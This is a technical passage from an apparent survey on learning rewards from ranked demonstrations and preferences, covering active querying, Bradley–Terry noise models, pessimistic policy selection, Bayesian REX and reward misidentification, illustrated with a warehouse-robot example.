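With two features, a method that chooses which pairs to have ranked can pick a pair whose boundary cuts the remaining range of directions in half. Seven such rankings reduce 360° to 2.8°, which is under 1% of the original range, so the formula in Corollary 1 becomes correct. Halving is also possible with more features, because some flat boundary through the origin always divides the remaining set into two equal volumes. No method can guarantee more than this, because a yes-or-no question splits the set in two and the true reward may be in the larger part.

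After the full warehouse ranking, the remaining directions run from −45° to 0°. The best next question would halve this range by comparing two runs, one with an extra delivery and about 2.4 extra collisions. The courier would prefer the other run, since 0.6 − 0.4 × 2.4 is negative. That leaves −45° to −22.5°, and every reward in that range leads the robot to P.

Balcan and Long analyze a method for any number of features that works in rounds. In each round, the learner fits a reward to the answers so far and then asks only about pairs that this reward scores almost equally. The threshold for "almost equally" halves from one round to the next. The number of questions needed is proportional to

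(n + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε)) × log(1/ε)

so reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the number of questions instead of multiplying it by ten. Their lower bound for any active method, n·log(1/ε), is close to this. The learner still has to look through about as many pairs as the passive learner does, but it asks for answers to far fewer of them. This suits a robot that can cheaply simulate many runs and needs a person only to judge them.

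Often the learner has a fixed set of recordings to rank. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, consider m items at known positions in n dimensions, ranked by their distance from an unknown reference point. They note that ranking by a linear score is a special case. Their algorithm takes the items in random order and compares a pair only if earlier comparisons don't already determine its order. On average, it needs at most a constant times n·log m comparisons. Choosing pairs at random instead requires almost all m(m−1)/2 comparisons.

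Suppose the reward is linear in two features and there are 20 recordings, which make 190 pairs. If all the pairs' feature differences point in different directions, their boundaries divide the possible rewards into 380 regions. A learner that picks comparisons at random can identify the right region only after drawing the two pairs whose boundaries enclose it. By Jamieson and Nowak's formula, it needs 135 of the 190 comparisons for an even chance of success. A learner that halves the number of possible regions with each comparison needs 9. Sorting the recordings without using their features can take at least 62.

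Jamieson and Nowak's average assumes that all possible rankings are equally likely and that every answer is correct. They also show that some arrangements of items can require at least m − 1 questions, even in two dimensions. In simulations with 100 random items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, their algorithm never used more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

### Recent methods

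Current methods for robots and language models build on the idea of informative questions, usually assuming that people sometimes answer wrongly. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot picks the pair of trajectories whose answer has the highest mutual information with the reward weights, meaning the answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. If people never made mistakes, this would mean choosing the question that splits the robot's remaining probability most evenly. The robot also decides which features it expects the person to attend to for each question.

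Neural-network rewards add a difficulty because they can have a huge number of parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) first trains the network on a small set of labeled comparisons, recording its parameters along the way. The learner then finds the few directions that account for most of the parameters' movement, and tracks its uncertainty only along those directions as it chooses new comparisons to have labeled. This reduces the effective number of dimensions, but the learner can then represent only rewards in that smaller space.

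The most detailed recent theory is by Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They consider a fixed pool of pairs of language model responses, a reward that is linear in known features, and a person who is more likely to choose the better response the further apart the two are. The learner has to put every pair in the pool in the right order. The main term in their bound on the number of questions is

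ρ* = min over allocations of [max over pairs of (uncertainty about the pair's reward difference)² / (true reward difference)²]

where an allocation is a way of dividing the questions among the pairs. A pair whose true difference is half as large therefore needs about four times as many questions, other things being equal. Zhao and Jun prove that no method can improve on this term by more than a constant, which depends on the largest reward difference in the pool. Their full bound has additional terms, including one for an initial phase that needs to know how predictable the person's answers can get.

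They also give an example with n unrelated pairs that are all easy to order except one, whose reward difference is a small number μ. A standard method that tries to reduce uncertainty everywhere needs on the order of n/μ² questions. Their simpler greedy method asks about the pair whose order is least settled and needs on the order of n + 1/μ². With 100 pairs and μ = 0.1, that is 10,000 questions for the standard method and 200 for theirs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They report that their methods also needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference data.

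Active selection doesn't always help much. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested it in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The selection rule favored prompts where the model was uncertain, then filtered pairs by their difference in reward. Random selection with the same budget was a strong baseline. A good pretrained model may already generate responses varied and relevant enough for random selection to work well, so the large gains predicted in theory may not carry over to similar settings.

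### How many demonstrations

Ranking m demonstrations gives the learner m(m−1)/2 ordered pairs, but all of them follow from the m − 1 comparisons between neighbors in the ranking. Twenty ranked demonstrations therefore provide 190 pairs but at most 19 independent constraints.

To bound the direction of the reward on all sides, the learner needs at least n comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With fewer, some direction v in the weight space is perpendicular to every feature difference. Adding any multiple of v to a consistent reward then leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so the learner can't tell whether v is good, bad or irrelevant. A strict ranking therefore needs at least n + 1 demonstrations. The warehouse has two features, so it needs at least three, and the ranking 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 is enough.

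Having enough comparisons doesn't guarantee that they are independent. In the warehouse, 2 ≻ 1 repeats the constraint from 4 ≻ 3. *From bocce to positivity* (2014) gives a three-dimensional example. Three planes through the origin normally divide space into eight regions, but only six if the directions perpendicular to the planes all lie in a single plane.

Automatically generated rankings are particularly prone to repeating the same constraint. For each Atari game, D-REX produces 20 runs at each of five noise levels, which gives 4,000 pairs with different levels. But if the average feature counts changed along a straight line as the noise increased, all the comparisons between levels would, on average, give the same constraint. The extra pairs would help average out the randomness of individual runs but would not constrain the reward in any other direction. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N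 Preference Data* (2026) cites a related result by Pukdee and colleagues for language model responses, in which the number of comparisons needed depends on the margin between the rewards of the compared responses and on how well the comparisons connect the responses to one another.

Even n independent comparisons may leave a wide range of rewards consistent with the rankings. With two features, for example, two comparisons with nearly identical feature differences are technically independent but leave almost half of all reward directions possible. Learning the reward requires at least n independent comparisons, but this minimum doesn't apply to beating the demonstrator.

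### Whether ambiguity is the right target

A single comparison can be enough to secure an improvement. If the only ranking is 4 ≻ 3, half of all reward directions are consistent with it. Q beats demonstration 4 under all of them, because the earlier argument for Q used only this comparison. The learner still has to look for a policy with this property. If it trains on an arbitrary consistent reward, about 40% of the remaining directions lead it to S.

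If a ranking guarantees that a policy beats the best demonstration, at most n of the ranking's comparisons are needed for the guarantee. This is because condition (a) requires the policy's feature difference from the best demonstration to be a nonnegative combination of the ranked differences, and by Carathéodory's theorem, n of those differences are always enough. In the warehouse, Q needs one comparison and P needs two, 4 ≻ 3 and 3 ≻ 2. The learner can't tell in advance which comparisons it will need, but the result means it never has to make the reward ambiguity tiny before it can guarantee an improvement.

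Even with random comparisons, the learner can become likely to beat the best demonstration long before it knows the reward precisely. The warehouse robot follows P or Q, both better than the best demonstration under the true reward, as long as the direction of its learned reward is between about −63° and 63°. The true direction is about −34°, so the nearer limit is about 30° away, and each random comparison has roughly a one-in-six chance of ruling out the rewards just beyond it. The other limit is too far away to matter much. After 18 random comparisons, about 5% of the reward directions remain on average, and there is a 96% chance that every consistent reward leads the robot to P or Q. Removing 99% of the directions would take 99 comparisons, but the extra 81 would add little to the robot's chances. With the 7 comparisons that Corollary 1 recommends for removing 99%, the chance is only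 about 71%.

Zhao and Jun make a similar case against reducing overall uncertainty. D-optimal design, a popular method for choosing questions, minimizes the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie. But Zhao and Jun point out that the order of a pair may already be clear even when the size of the difference is very uncertain. Another question about that pair shrinks the volume without changing any decision. Asking about a pair whose difference could be positive or negative is more useful, even if the estimate of that difference is already fairly precise.

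However, Zhao and Jun's own target is also more than a learner needs to beat a demonstrator. They want every pair in the right order, and they criticize earlier work for measuring only how good the chosen response is, because a reward model can pick the best of three responses while misordering the other two. That mistake is harmless for a learner that only has to outperform its demonstrations. The warehouse robot, for example, doesn't need to know whether S is worse than standing idle. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the policy trained on it.

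If the learner knows which policies are achievable, it can ask questions whose answers affect which policy it chooses. After the full ranking, it only needs to learn whether to follow P or Q. If a person watched a run of each and preferred P, that one answer would settle the choice, although the remaining rewards would still range from −45° to −18°.

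## Rankings that are noisy or incomplete

A person can settle the warehouse robot's choice by watching P and Q and correctly saying which is better. But if the learner treats every answer as a hard constraint, one mistake can exclude the true reward. For example, if the person correctly ranks demonstration 4 above 3 but wrongly ranks 2 above 3, the reward must satisfy a + b > 0 and b > 0. Every such reward favors collisions and leads the robot to Q or S. If the person instead correctly ranks 4 above 3 and 3 above 2 but wrongly ranks 2 above 4, the answers form a cycle and no reward fits them.

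### The Bradley–Terry model

Methods such as T-REX assume that people make mistakes and that they make more of them when two options are close. The usual version of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If demonstrations i and j have returns Jᵢ and Jⱼ, the probability that a person prefers i is

P(i ≻ j) = σ(β(Jᵢ − Jⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

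The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the answers are random guesses, and as β grows they approach perfect accuracy. The true returns of demonstrations 4 and 3 differ by 0.2, so a person with β = 1 prefers demonstration 4 only 55% of the time, compared with 88% for a person with β = 10.

The learner chooses the reward that makes the answers it received most probable. This is the reward with the largest sum of log σ(β(Ĵᵢ − Ĵⱼ)) over all comparisons i ≻ j, where Ĵ is the return under that reward. Brown and colleagues train T-REX's neural network this way, with β fixed at 1. A wrong answer lowers the true reward's sum but can't rule it out.

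A comparison used as a hard constraint depends only on which of two returns is higher, and repeating it has no effect. A likelihood also rises with the margin between the returns, and each repetition counts again. Fitting produces a single reward, so repeated comparisons can shift the result from one reward consistent with the rankings to another.

The warehouse robot example shows the effect, though this calculation does not come from a source. Suppose the learner has the correct answers 4 ≻ 3 and 3 ≻ 2, and the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. Maximizing the likelihood leads it to P if it assumes that β is above about 3.5, and to Q otherwise. Adding 2 ≻ 1, which only repeats the constraint from 4 ≻ 3, raises the threshold to about 6.1, because counting a + b > 0 twice makes the fitted reward penalize collisions less. For very large β, the weights approach the ratio 2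 to −1, which is also the result of maximizing the smallest gap.

T-REX tolerates moderate ranking error in practice. Brown and colleagues swapped randomly chosen neighbors in the ranking of Hopper demonstrations, and performance held up reasonably well until about 15% of all pairs were in the wrong order. Swapping neighbors mostly misorders demonstrations of similar quality, so this test is easier than one with errors scattered over all pairs.

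T-REX was also tested with rankings from paid crowdworkers, who compared pairs of Atari gameplay videos. Each pair received six answers, and the most common one was kept. Pairs that ended in a tie or left most workers unsure were dropped. The remaining labels agreed with the game scores between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. With these labels, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in 5 of 8 games, compared with 7 of 8 when the rankings were correct.

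T-REX also adds noise to the labels. It trains on thousands of short clips cut from the demonstrations and labels each pair of clips by which full run ranked higher. A clip from the better run can be worse than a clip from the worse run, so some labels are wrong. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues reduced the problem by starting the better run's clip no earlier than the worse run's, since play tends to progress over time. On Enduro, rewards learned from short clips didn't lead to a policy that scored any points, so Brown and colleagues had to use full runs.

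### Correct comparisons that lead to the wrong reward

Kim and colleagues construct an example in which every comparison is true, but the reward fitted with the likelihood still favors the wrong action (the ranking half of Proposition 3.9).

A learner chooses once among three actions. The true reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the other two. There are three kinds of demonstrator:

| Demonstrator | Behavior | True return |
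|---|---|---|
| g | Always takes action 1 | 1 |
| u (two of them) | Takes action 1 with a small probability ρ, otherwise action 2 | ρ |
| b | Always takes action 3 | 0 |

The learner receives one comparison u ≻ b for each u, plus the comparison g ≻ b. It fits nonnegative rewards that sum to 1, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood with β = 1.

Giving action 3 any reward can only hurt the fit, because moving that reward to action 2 raises the score of both u and g relative to b. So the fitted reward has the form (t, 1 − t, 0). With ρ = 0.01, the log-likelihood is

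L(t) = 2 log σ(0.99 − 0.98t) + log σ(t)

Its slope at t = 0 is −1.96 × σ(−0.99) + σ(0), which is about −0.03. The function is concave, so the slope stays negative as t increases and the maximum is at t = 0. The learner therefore gives all the reward to action 2. Under this reward, the truly best action has a suboptimality of 1, the largest possible value. A policy trained on this reward takes action 2 and has a true return of 0, as low as b's.

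The wrong reward (0, 1, 0) gives each of the two u ≻ b rankings a probability of 73% and g ≻ b a probability of 50%, for a product of 0.27. The true reward gives each u ≻ b 50% and g ≻ b 73%, for a product of 0.18. The wrong reward fits better because the rankings include two copies of u and only one g.

The data never compare g with u, although g is far better. Adding the missing comparisons repairs the estimate, by a calculation that is not in the paper. Each g ≻ u adds log σ(0.99(2t − 1)) to the total. It is still best to give action 3 nothing, because moving its reward to action 1 improves every comparison. With both g ≻ u comparisons included, the slope at t = 1 is

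−1.96 × σ(−0.01) + σ(−1) + 3.96 × σ(−0.99) ≈ 0.37

The slope is positive there and larger everywhere below, so the maximum is at t = 1 and the learner recovers the true reward exactly. Smaller changes also work:

| Comparisons | Fitted reward | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| u ≻ b twice, g ≻ b | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| u ≻ b once, g ≻ b | (0.52, 0.48, 0) | 1 |
| u ≻ b twice, g ≻ b, g ≻ u once | (0.89, 0.11, 0) | 1 |
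| u ≻ b twice, g ≻ b, g ≻ u twice | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

The failure therefore occurs only when the ranking is incomplete and a comparison is repeated. If the ranking is complete, the learner chooses action 1 regardless of how many copies of u there are, because each copy adds the comparison g ≻ u as well as u ≻ b.

This limits how far the example applies to T-REX, which normally receives a full ranking and trains on all its pairs. Kim and colleagues say the example also applies to D-REX. But D-REX compares runs from every pair of different noise levels, so it wouldn't omit g ≻ u if g and u were at different levels. Incomplete comparisons do arise when people label pairs and skip the difficult ones, as the crowdworkers did. Kim and colleagues' own method has an advantage in this example because its input includes an upper bound of zero on g's suboptimality, which already identifies action 1 as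 optimal.

The data also don't fit the model. Someone who answered according to the Bradley–Terry model, with β = 1 and the true reward, would prefer u to b only slightly more than half the time, and g to b 73% of the time. After thousands of such answers, only the true reward would match both frequencies, even without any comparison of g and u, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of each margin. In the example nobody makes mistakes, so the learner wrongly infers a large margin from two wins out of two.

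### How many noisy comparisons a learner needs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze rewards learned from answers that do follow the model. In their main setting, which has one step, the learner sees a situation, such as a prompt to a language model, and picks an action, such as a response. The reward is linear in n known features, and the learner has k comparisons that someone else already collected.

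For a policy chosen by a cautious rule described below, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the suboptimality gap is at most

C × √((n + log(1/δ)) / (κ²k)) × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(Φ* − v)‖

Here C is an unspecified constant, and the formula omits a small correction for cases where the matrix Σ can't be inverted.

Because of the square root, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. When there are many features, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of features. The constant κ is 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)), where M is a limit on the size of any reward. Raising M from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound by almost 900. When the gap in reward between two options is huge, the person nearly always gives the same answer, so another answer reveals little about the size of the gap.

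The last factor measures coverage. Σ is the average, over the comparisons, of the outer product of each feature difference with itself, so it records how much the compared options varied in each direction. Φ* holds the average features of the best policy, and v is any reference point the learner chooses. The factor is small if the comparisons varied a lot in the direction from v to Φ*, and it grows without limit as that variation approaches zero. The comparisons therefore have to cover only the best policy, not every policy.

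Suppose a person compares the warehouse demonstrations in neighboring pairs (4 and 3, 3 and 2, and 2 and 1), each equally often. With demonstration 4 as the reference point, the coverage factor is 3.7 for P and 2.4 for Q. Q has the lower factor even though it is twice as far from demonstration 4 in feature counts, because it lies in the direction that two of the three pairs test.

Coverage affects how many comparisons are needed. If the answers follow the model with β = 1, the standard error of P's estimated gain over demonstration 4 after k comparisons is about 7.5/√k. P's true gain is 1.0, so it takes about 150 comparisons for the gain to equal 1.645 standard errors, the usual margin for 95% confidence that a quantity is positive. Q has a smaller standard error, 4.9/√k, but its true gain is only 0.4, so it needs about 410 comparisons. With perfectly reliable answers, two comparisons were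 enough for P and one for Q.

In both cases, the number needed is proportional to the squared uncertainty divided by the squared gain. The main term in Zhao and Jun's analysis of actively chosen questions has the same form.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with more than six features and enough comparisons, no method can improve on their rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same limit on coverage. Their results extend to comparisons of whole trajectories, as in ranked demonstrations, with each trajectory's features summed over its steps.

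A person may also rank several options at once. In the Plackett–Luce model, the person picks a first option, with each option's chance proportional to e raised to its reward, then picks again from the rest in the same way. Many systems, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, instead split each ranking into pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model as if each pair were a separate answer. For the true warehouse returns, the Plackett–Luce probability of the ranking 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 is 28%, while multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 24%. Zhu and colleagues show that both approaches converge to the true reward, but that fitting the full ranking is more accurate when there is a lot of data.

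### Why a cautious learner can do better

The obvious approach, training the policy that scores highest under the fitted reward, can fail however much data there is. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a four-action problem in which that policy's expected suboptimality gap is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons k above one. In the same problem, the cautious rule's gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

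One wrong answer about a rarely tested feature can cause this kind of failure. Suppose the warehouse learner has thousands of noisy comparisons of demonstrations 4 and 3, which establish that a + b is about 0.2, but only one comparison of 3 and 2. At β = 1, the person has a 40% chance of getting that one wrong. If they do, maximizing the likelihood pushes b as high as the limit on the weights allows, giving weights of about (−0.4, 0.6). The robot then follows S, with a true return of −0.6. If the answer is right, the same procedure gives (0.6, −0.4) and the robot follows P. More comparisons of 4 and 3 don't change the 40% chance that the robot does worse than every demonstration.

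Zhu and colleagues' cautious rule is called pessimism. The learner builds a confidence set, a region around the fitted weights that contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. It then scores each policy by its lowest value over that set, w·(Φ − v), and picks the policy with the highest score. A policy that depends on a poorly tested feature gets a low score, because some weights in the set give it a low value.

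In the example, the set contains weights with a + b near 0.2 and almost any b. Either P or S could be much worse than demonstration 4, but Q's gain is 2(a + b), or about 0.4, whatever b is. The cautious robot follows Q and gets a return of 1.0 whatever the single answer is. Training on the fitted reward gives a return of 1.6 or −0.6, with an average of 0.72.

Setting v to the feature counts of the best demonstration makes the score a lower bound on the policy's gain over that demonstration, although Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this use. The rule then becomes the noisy counterpart of choosing the largest guaranteed gain. If the robot can reproduce the demonstration, it can always achieve a score of zero. So with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen policy is no worse than the best demonstration, and it is better whenever its score is positive.

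The bound also gives a condition similar to Theorem 1's. The learner beats the demonstrator, with the stated probability, if the demonstrator's suboptimality gap is larger than the bound. Theorem 1 took the reward error as given, but this bound shrinks as comparisons accumulate, so the condition will hold with enough comparisons if the demonstrator is suboptimal and the comparisons cover the best policy.

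The guarantee requires known features, a linear reward and answers that follow the model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may not be directly applicable when the reward is a neural network. They suggest approximations, such as the penalty InstructGPT uses to keep the trained policy close to the original one.

### Estimating the chance of beating the best demonstration

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of fitting a single reward. It updates a prior with the likelihood of the comparisons to get a posterior. The probability that a policy beats the best demonstration is then the total posterior probability of the rewards under which it does.

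*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) made this practical for Atari games with a method called Bayesian REX. The method first trains a neural network on the demonstrations to describe each game frame with 64 features, then freezes those features and models the reward as a weighted sum of them. A sampling procedure called Markov chain Monte Carlo explores the possible weights by proposing a small random change to the current weights at each step. It accepts the change if the new weights are more probable. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new weights' probability divided by the current weights' probability.

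Each step needs only the total features of each demonstration, which the learner computes once. With 66 comparisons, 100,000 steps took about five minutes on a laptop. Older Bayesian methods train a policy for every proposed reward, which would take more than ten hours per step on these games.

To evaluate a policy, the learner runs it 100 times, averages its feature counts, and multiplies them by each sampled weight vector to get a distribution of possible returns. Brown and colleagues report the 5th percentile of this distribution as a lower bound that the true return exceeds with 95% confidence. The method can be extended slightly to estimate the probability that the policy beats the best demonstration. The learner subtracts that demonstration's feature counts from the policy's average before multiplying by the weights, then calculates the share of samples in which the result is positive.

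The following example applies this to the warehouse. It uses all six pairs from the full ranking, weight vectors of length 1 as in Bayesian REX, and a prior that makes every direction equally likely. On average, a person would rank about 65% of the pairs correctly at β = 1 and about 98% at β = 10.

| Policy | Chance of beating demonstration 4, β = 1 | β = 10 | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 77% | over 99% | 1.0 |
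| Q | 92% | 98% | 0.4 |
| S | 61% | 10% | −1.2 |

Both columns use the same answers and differ only in the assumed reliability, β. At β = 1 the learner infers that S, the worst policy, probably beats the best demonstration. It also prefers Q to P, because the ranking tests Q's advantage more heavily. A learner that assumes the wrong β can be much too confident or much too cautious, and the right value can't be determined from correct answers alone.

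Using all pairs has a similar effect. Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs but only 11 comparisons between adjacent demonstrations. The likelihood multiplies all 66 terms as if a person had judged each pair independently, so the resulting distribution can be narrower than the evidence justifies.

The prior can also exclude the true reward. For Atari, Bayesian REX allows only rewards under which the worst demonstration has a nonnegative return. Brown and colleagues argue that this only shifts the range of returns, but it can do more than that if no combination of the features adds a constant to every return. In the warehouse example, demonstration 1 has a true return of −0.2, so this prior would rule out the true reward.

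Brown and colleagues say that their bounds are safe only if the learned features are good, the sampler has explored the distribution well, and the preferences are accurate. They tested whether the bounds rank policies correctly, but not whether true returns fall below the bounds only 5% of the time, as they should at the stated confidence level.

### What the Bayesian method achieved

On small problems, correct rankings of very poor behavior were as useful as optimal demonstrations. Brown and colleagues generated 100 random 6 × 6 grids with four features, ranked the behavior of a robot that moved at random, and measured how far the learned policy fell short of the best one. They compared the results with those of an older Bayesian method that received the same number of optimal demonstrations.

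| Number of demonstrations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked random behavior, Bayesian REX | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Optimal demonstrations, older method | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 |

With four features, a ranking needs at least five demonstrations to bound the reward on all sides. This is consistent with the large losses with two demonstrations and the sharp drop by ten. When the older method received the random behavior without its ranking, its loss stayed near 3 even with 30 demonstrations.

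In all five Atari games tested, policies trained on the average sampled reward scored higher than the best of 12 demonstrations. The relative margin was smallest on Seaquest (735 against 600) and largest on Breakout (391 against 32). The rankings came from the true game scores, so these results don't test noisy rankings.

The lower bounds on return were useful but unreliable. A learned reward that favors survival can make a policy that does nothing look good. On Beam Rider, such a policy lasted almost 100,000 steps and scored 0. Its average predicted return was 102.5, higher than the 57.6 of a competent policy that scored 2,587. Its lower bound was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the competent policy, so the bounds ranked the two policies correctly.

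On Breakout, the lower bound ranked two policies in the wrong order. A policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 but had a lower bound of −370, while a policy that never released the ball scored 0 and had a lower bound of 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that the good policy looked risky because it hit the upper layers of bricks, which no demonstration had reached. Nothing in the rankings showed that hitting them was good. On Seaquest, the policy that did nothing had a high average prediction and a high lower bound.

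Adding rankings of the learner's own behavior corrected the errors in both games. On Breakout, Brown and colleagues added one run each from the good policy and the idle policy, ranked the good run above the original demonstrations and the idle run below them, and sampled again. The lower bound rose to 289 for the good policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one. On Seaquest, adding one ranked stretch of doing nothing was enough.

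## Features and situations the demonstrations do not cover

Better behavior tends to reach situations that worse behavior never does, such as the upper layers of bricks in Breakout. Theorem 1 accounts for these situations because ‖ε‖∞ covers every state, visited or not. But a learner that fits a ranking adjusts its reward only on the states in the ranked runs, and even there it compares only the runs' total rewards.

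### A feature that never varies

Suppose the warehouse also has an emergency exit, and a third feature, blocking, measures how much the robot obstructs it. The blocking count is zero for all four demonstrations, the idle robot, P, Q and S. The demonstrator cares a great deal about the exit, so the true weights are (0.6, −0.4, −1). (Halving all three would bring their total size within the earlier limit without changing how the policies rank.) A new policy, B, saves time by stacking parcels in front of the exit. Its counts are (4.5, 2, 5).

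| Weight on blocking | Return of P | Return of Q | Return of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (true) | 1.6 | 1.0 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The ranked demonstrations all have the same value for the third feature, blocking, so the full ranking 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 puts no limit on its weight c. Covering three features takes at least four demonstrations with independent feature differences, and the differences here are not independent.

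B differs from P by (0.5, 0, 5), so it scores higher than P whenever c is greater than −a/10. If all directions of the three weights are equally likely, B is the best policy for about 52% of the rewards consistent with the ranking. Under any of those rewards, the robot chooses B and gets a true return of −3.1, far below the worst demonstration's.

Leaving the weight at zero isn't a safe default either, as the table shows. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues suggest that adding noise to a cloned policy acts as a kind of feature selection. They argue that if a feature is equally common at every noise level, it probably has no effect on the true reward and the learner can ignore it. But a demonstrator may avoid something in every run because it matters so much. If the noisy robot never did any blocking, blocking would be equally common at every noise level, and ignoring it would lead the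 robot to B.

The learned weights (0.6, −0.4, 0) reproduce the true returns of all four demonstrations. Their error is zero in every state the demonstrations visited, but −1 in a state with the exit fully blocked. Theorem 1's error term is then 2 × 1/0.1 = 20, which exceeds the gap of 1.4, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

P and Q are still certain to beat demonstration 4, because neither touches the exit. A learner that maximizes its guaranteed gain would choose P, Q or a mix of the two, and avoid B. The same caution would make it miss reward when the untested feature is good, as the upper bricks in Breakout were.

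One more comparison removes the danger. If a person watches B in a simulator and ranks demonstration 4 above it, then c must be below −0.3a + 0.2b. Since b is negative, this rules out every reward under which B is better than P. This extends to any finite set of policies by an argument not taken from any source. The learner trains on any reward consistent with the rankings, and a person compares the resulting policy with the best demonstration. If the person prefers the policy, the learner has improved on the demonstrations. If not, no reward consistent with the new ranking can make that policy optimal, because the demonstration is achievable and scores higher. Each round without an improvement eliminates at least one policy. If the answers are correct and an improvement exists, the best policy is never eliminated, so the learner eventually finds an improvement.

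### A small average error

Demonstrations can at best show that the reward error is small on average in the situations they cover. The following bound, derived for this report, shows when that is enough to produce better-than-demonstrator behavior.

Let δ be the average absolute reward error over the states the demonstrator visits, weighted by how much discounted time it spends in each. Let C(π) be the largest factor by which a policy π visits any state more often than the demonstrator does. The average error that π meets is then at most C(π)·δ per step. If π̂ is exactly optimal for the learned reward, the argument that removed ε_Φ from Theorem 1 gives

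J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (C(π*) + C(π̂)) × δ/(1−γ)

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the learned policy is certain to beat the average warehouse demonstration if the two factors add up to less than 14.

Now suppose the demonstrator fully blocks the exit 1% of the time and the learner still gives blocking no weight. The average error is only 0.01, but B blocks the exit half the time, 50 times as often as the demonstrator, so the right side is at least 5.1. The actual loss from following B instead of P is 4.7, which is close to the bound. If the demonstrator never visits a state that one of the policies uses, the factor is infinite, and even perfect accuracy on the demonstrations gives no guarantee.

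The learner can restore a guarantee by considering only policies that stay close to the demonstrator. The proof holds even if π* isn't optimal, so any permitted policy can take its place. If the learner considers only policies with C at most 5, for example, the right side is at most 1.0. The policy it chooses then beats the average demonstration as long as some permitted policy beats that average by more than 1.0. But the restriction also rules out improvements that require doing something new.

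### Features that rise together

A feature that varies in the demonstrations can still mislead the learner if it always varies together with another feature. For example, the third feature could be driving, the distance the robot covers, instead of the exit. The demonstrator doesn't care about driving, but the driving count equals the delivering count in all four demonstrations because every delivery takes a trip.

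The ranking then constrains only the sum of the two weights. The weights (0.3, −0.4, 0.3) give all four demonstrations exactly their true returns. Learners commonly break ties between equally good fits by choosing the smallest squared weights, which would produce this even split. Under these weights, a robot that circles the empty yard all day, with counts (0, 0, 10), has a return of 3.0, although its true return is 0. P, with a driving count of 4, has a return of 1.6. More demonstrations of the same kind would not reveal the problem, and neither would a test on held-out pairs, because the learner would order those pairs perfectly.

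*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion. It gives a related example from the game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right and an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. CoinRun agents train on the true reward, so the coincidence affects the policy directly. In the warehouse example, it makes the learned reward wrong, so even a perfectly trained policy behaves incorrectly.

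Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran the most systematic experiments, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated tasks, in which a two-jointed arm touches a target (Reacher), a robot feeds a person, and a robot scratches a person's itch. For each task they trained an expert on the true reward and mixed random actions into its behavior at six rates from 0% to 100%, much as D-REX does. This produced 324 runs, or 52,326 pairs, which they labeled without error using the true reward. They fitted a neural network to the labels and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.

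| Task | Test pairs ordered correctly | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Some of the ranked runs came from the expert with no added noise, so the learner only had to match the best behavior it had seen, but it fell far short. Poor training doesn't explain the failures, because the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one on every task. On Reacher, the bad policy's return was 45.0 and the good policy's was 3.4.

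On Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but in the training runs faster joint movement was slightly correlated with higher reward. The network learned a small bonus for speed, and spinning was so much faster than anything in the training runs that the bonus added up to a large return. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant features from the network's input, performance improved greatly.

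Removing irrelevant features didn't help on the feeding task because the misleading feature was relevant. Most runs brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so moving it backward almost always improved the reward. The network learned to keep rewarding backward movement past the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon toward and even behind the person's head.

More data of the same kind helped only sometimes. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate on feeding from 6% to 60%. On Reacher, the same increase raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% but lowered the true return from −13.3 to −42.7. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one once there were 7,140 pairs. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward being simple, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed.

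On the feeding task, they also measured the EPIC distance to the true reward for a reward learned from perfect labels and for one learned from noisy labels. In the situations from the training runs, the noisy-label reward was closer to the true one (0.136 against 0.165). In the situations that the trained policies visited, it was farther away (0.164 against 0.130). This is direct evidence that a small reward error on the demonstrations doesn't imply a small error in the situations the new policy visits.

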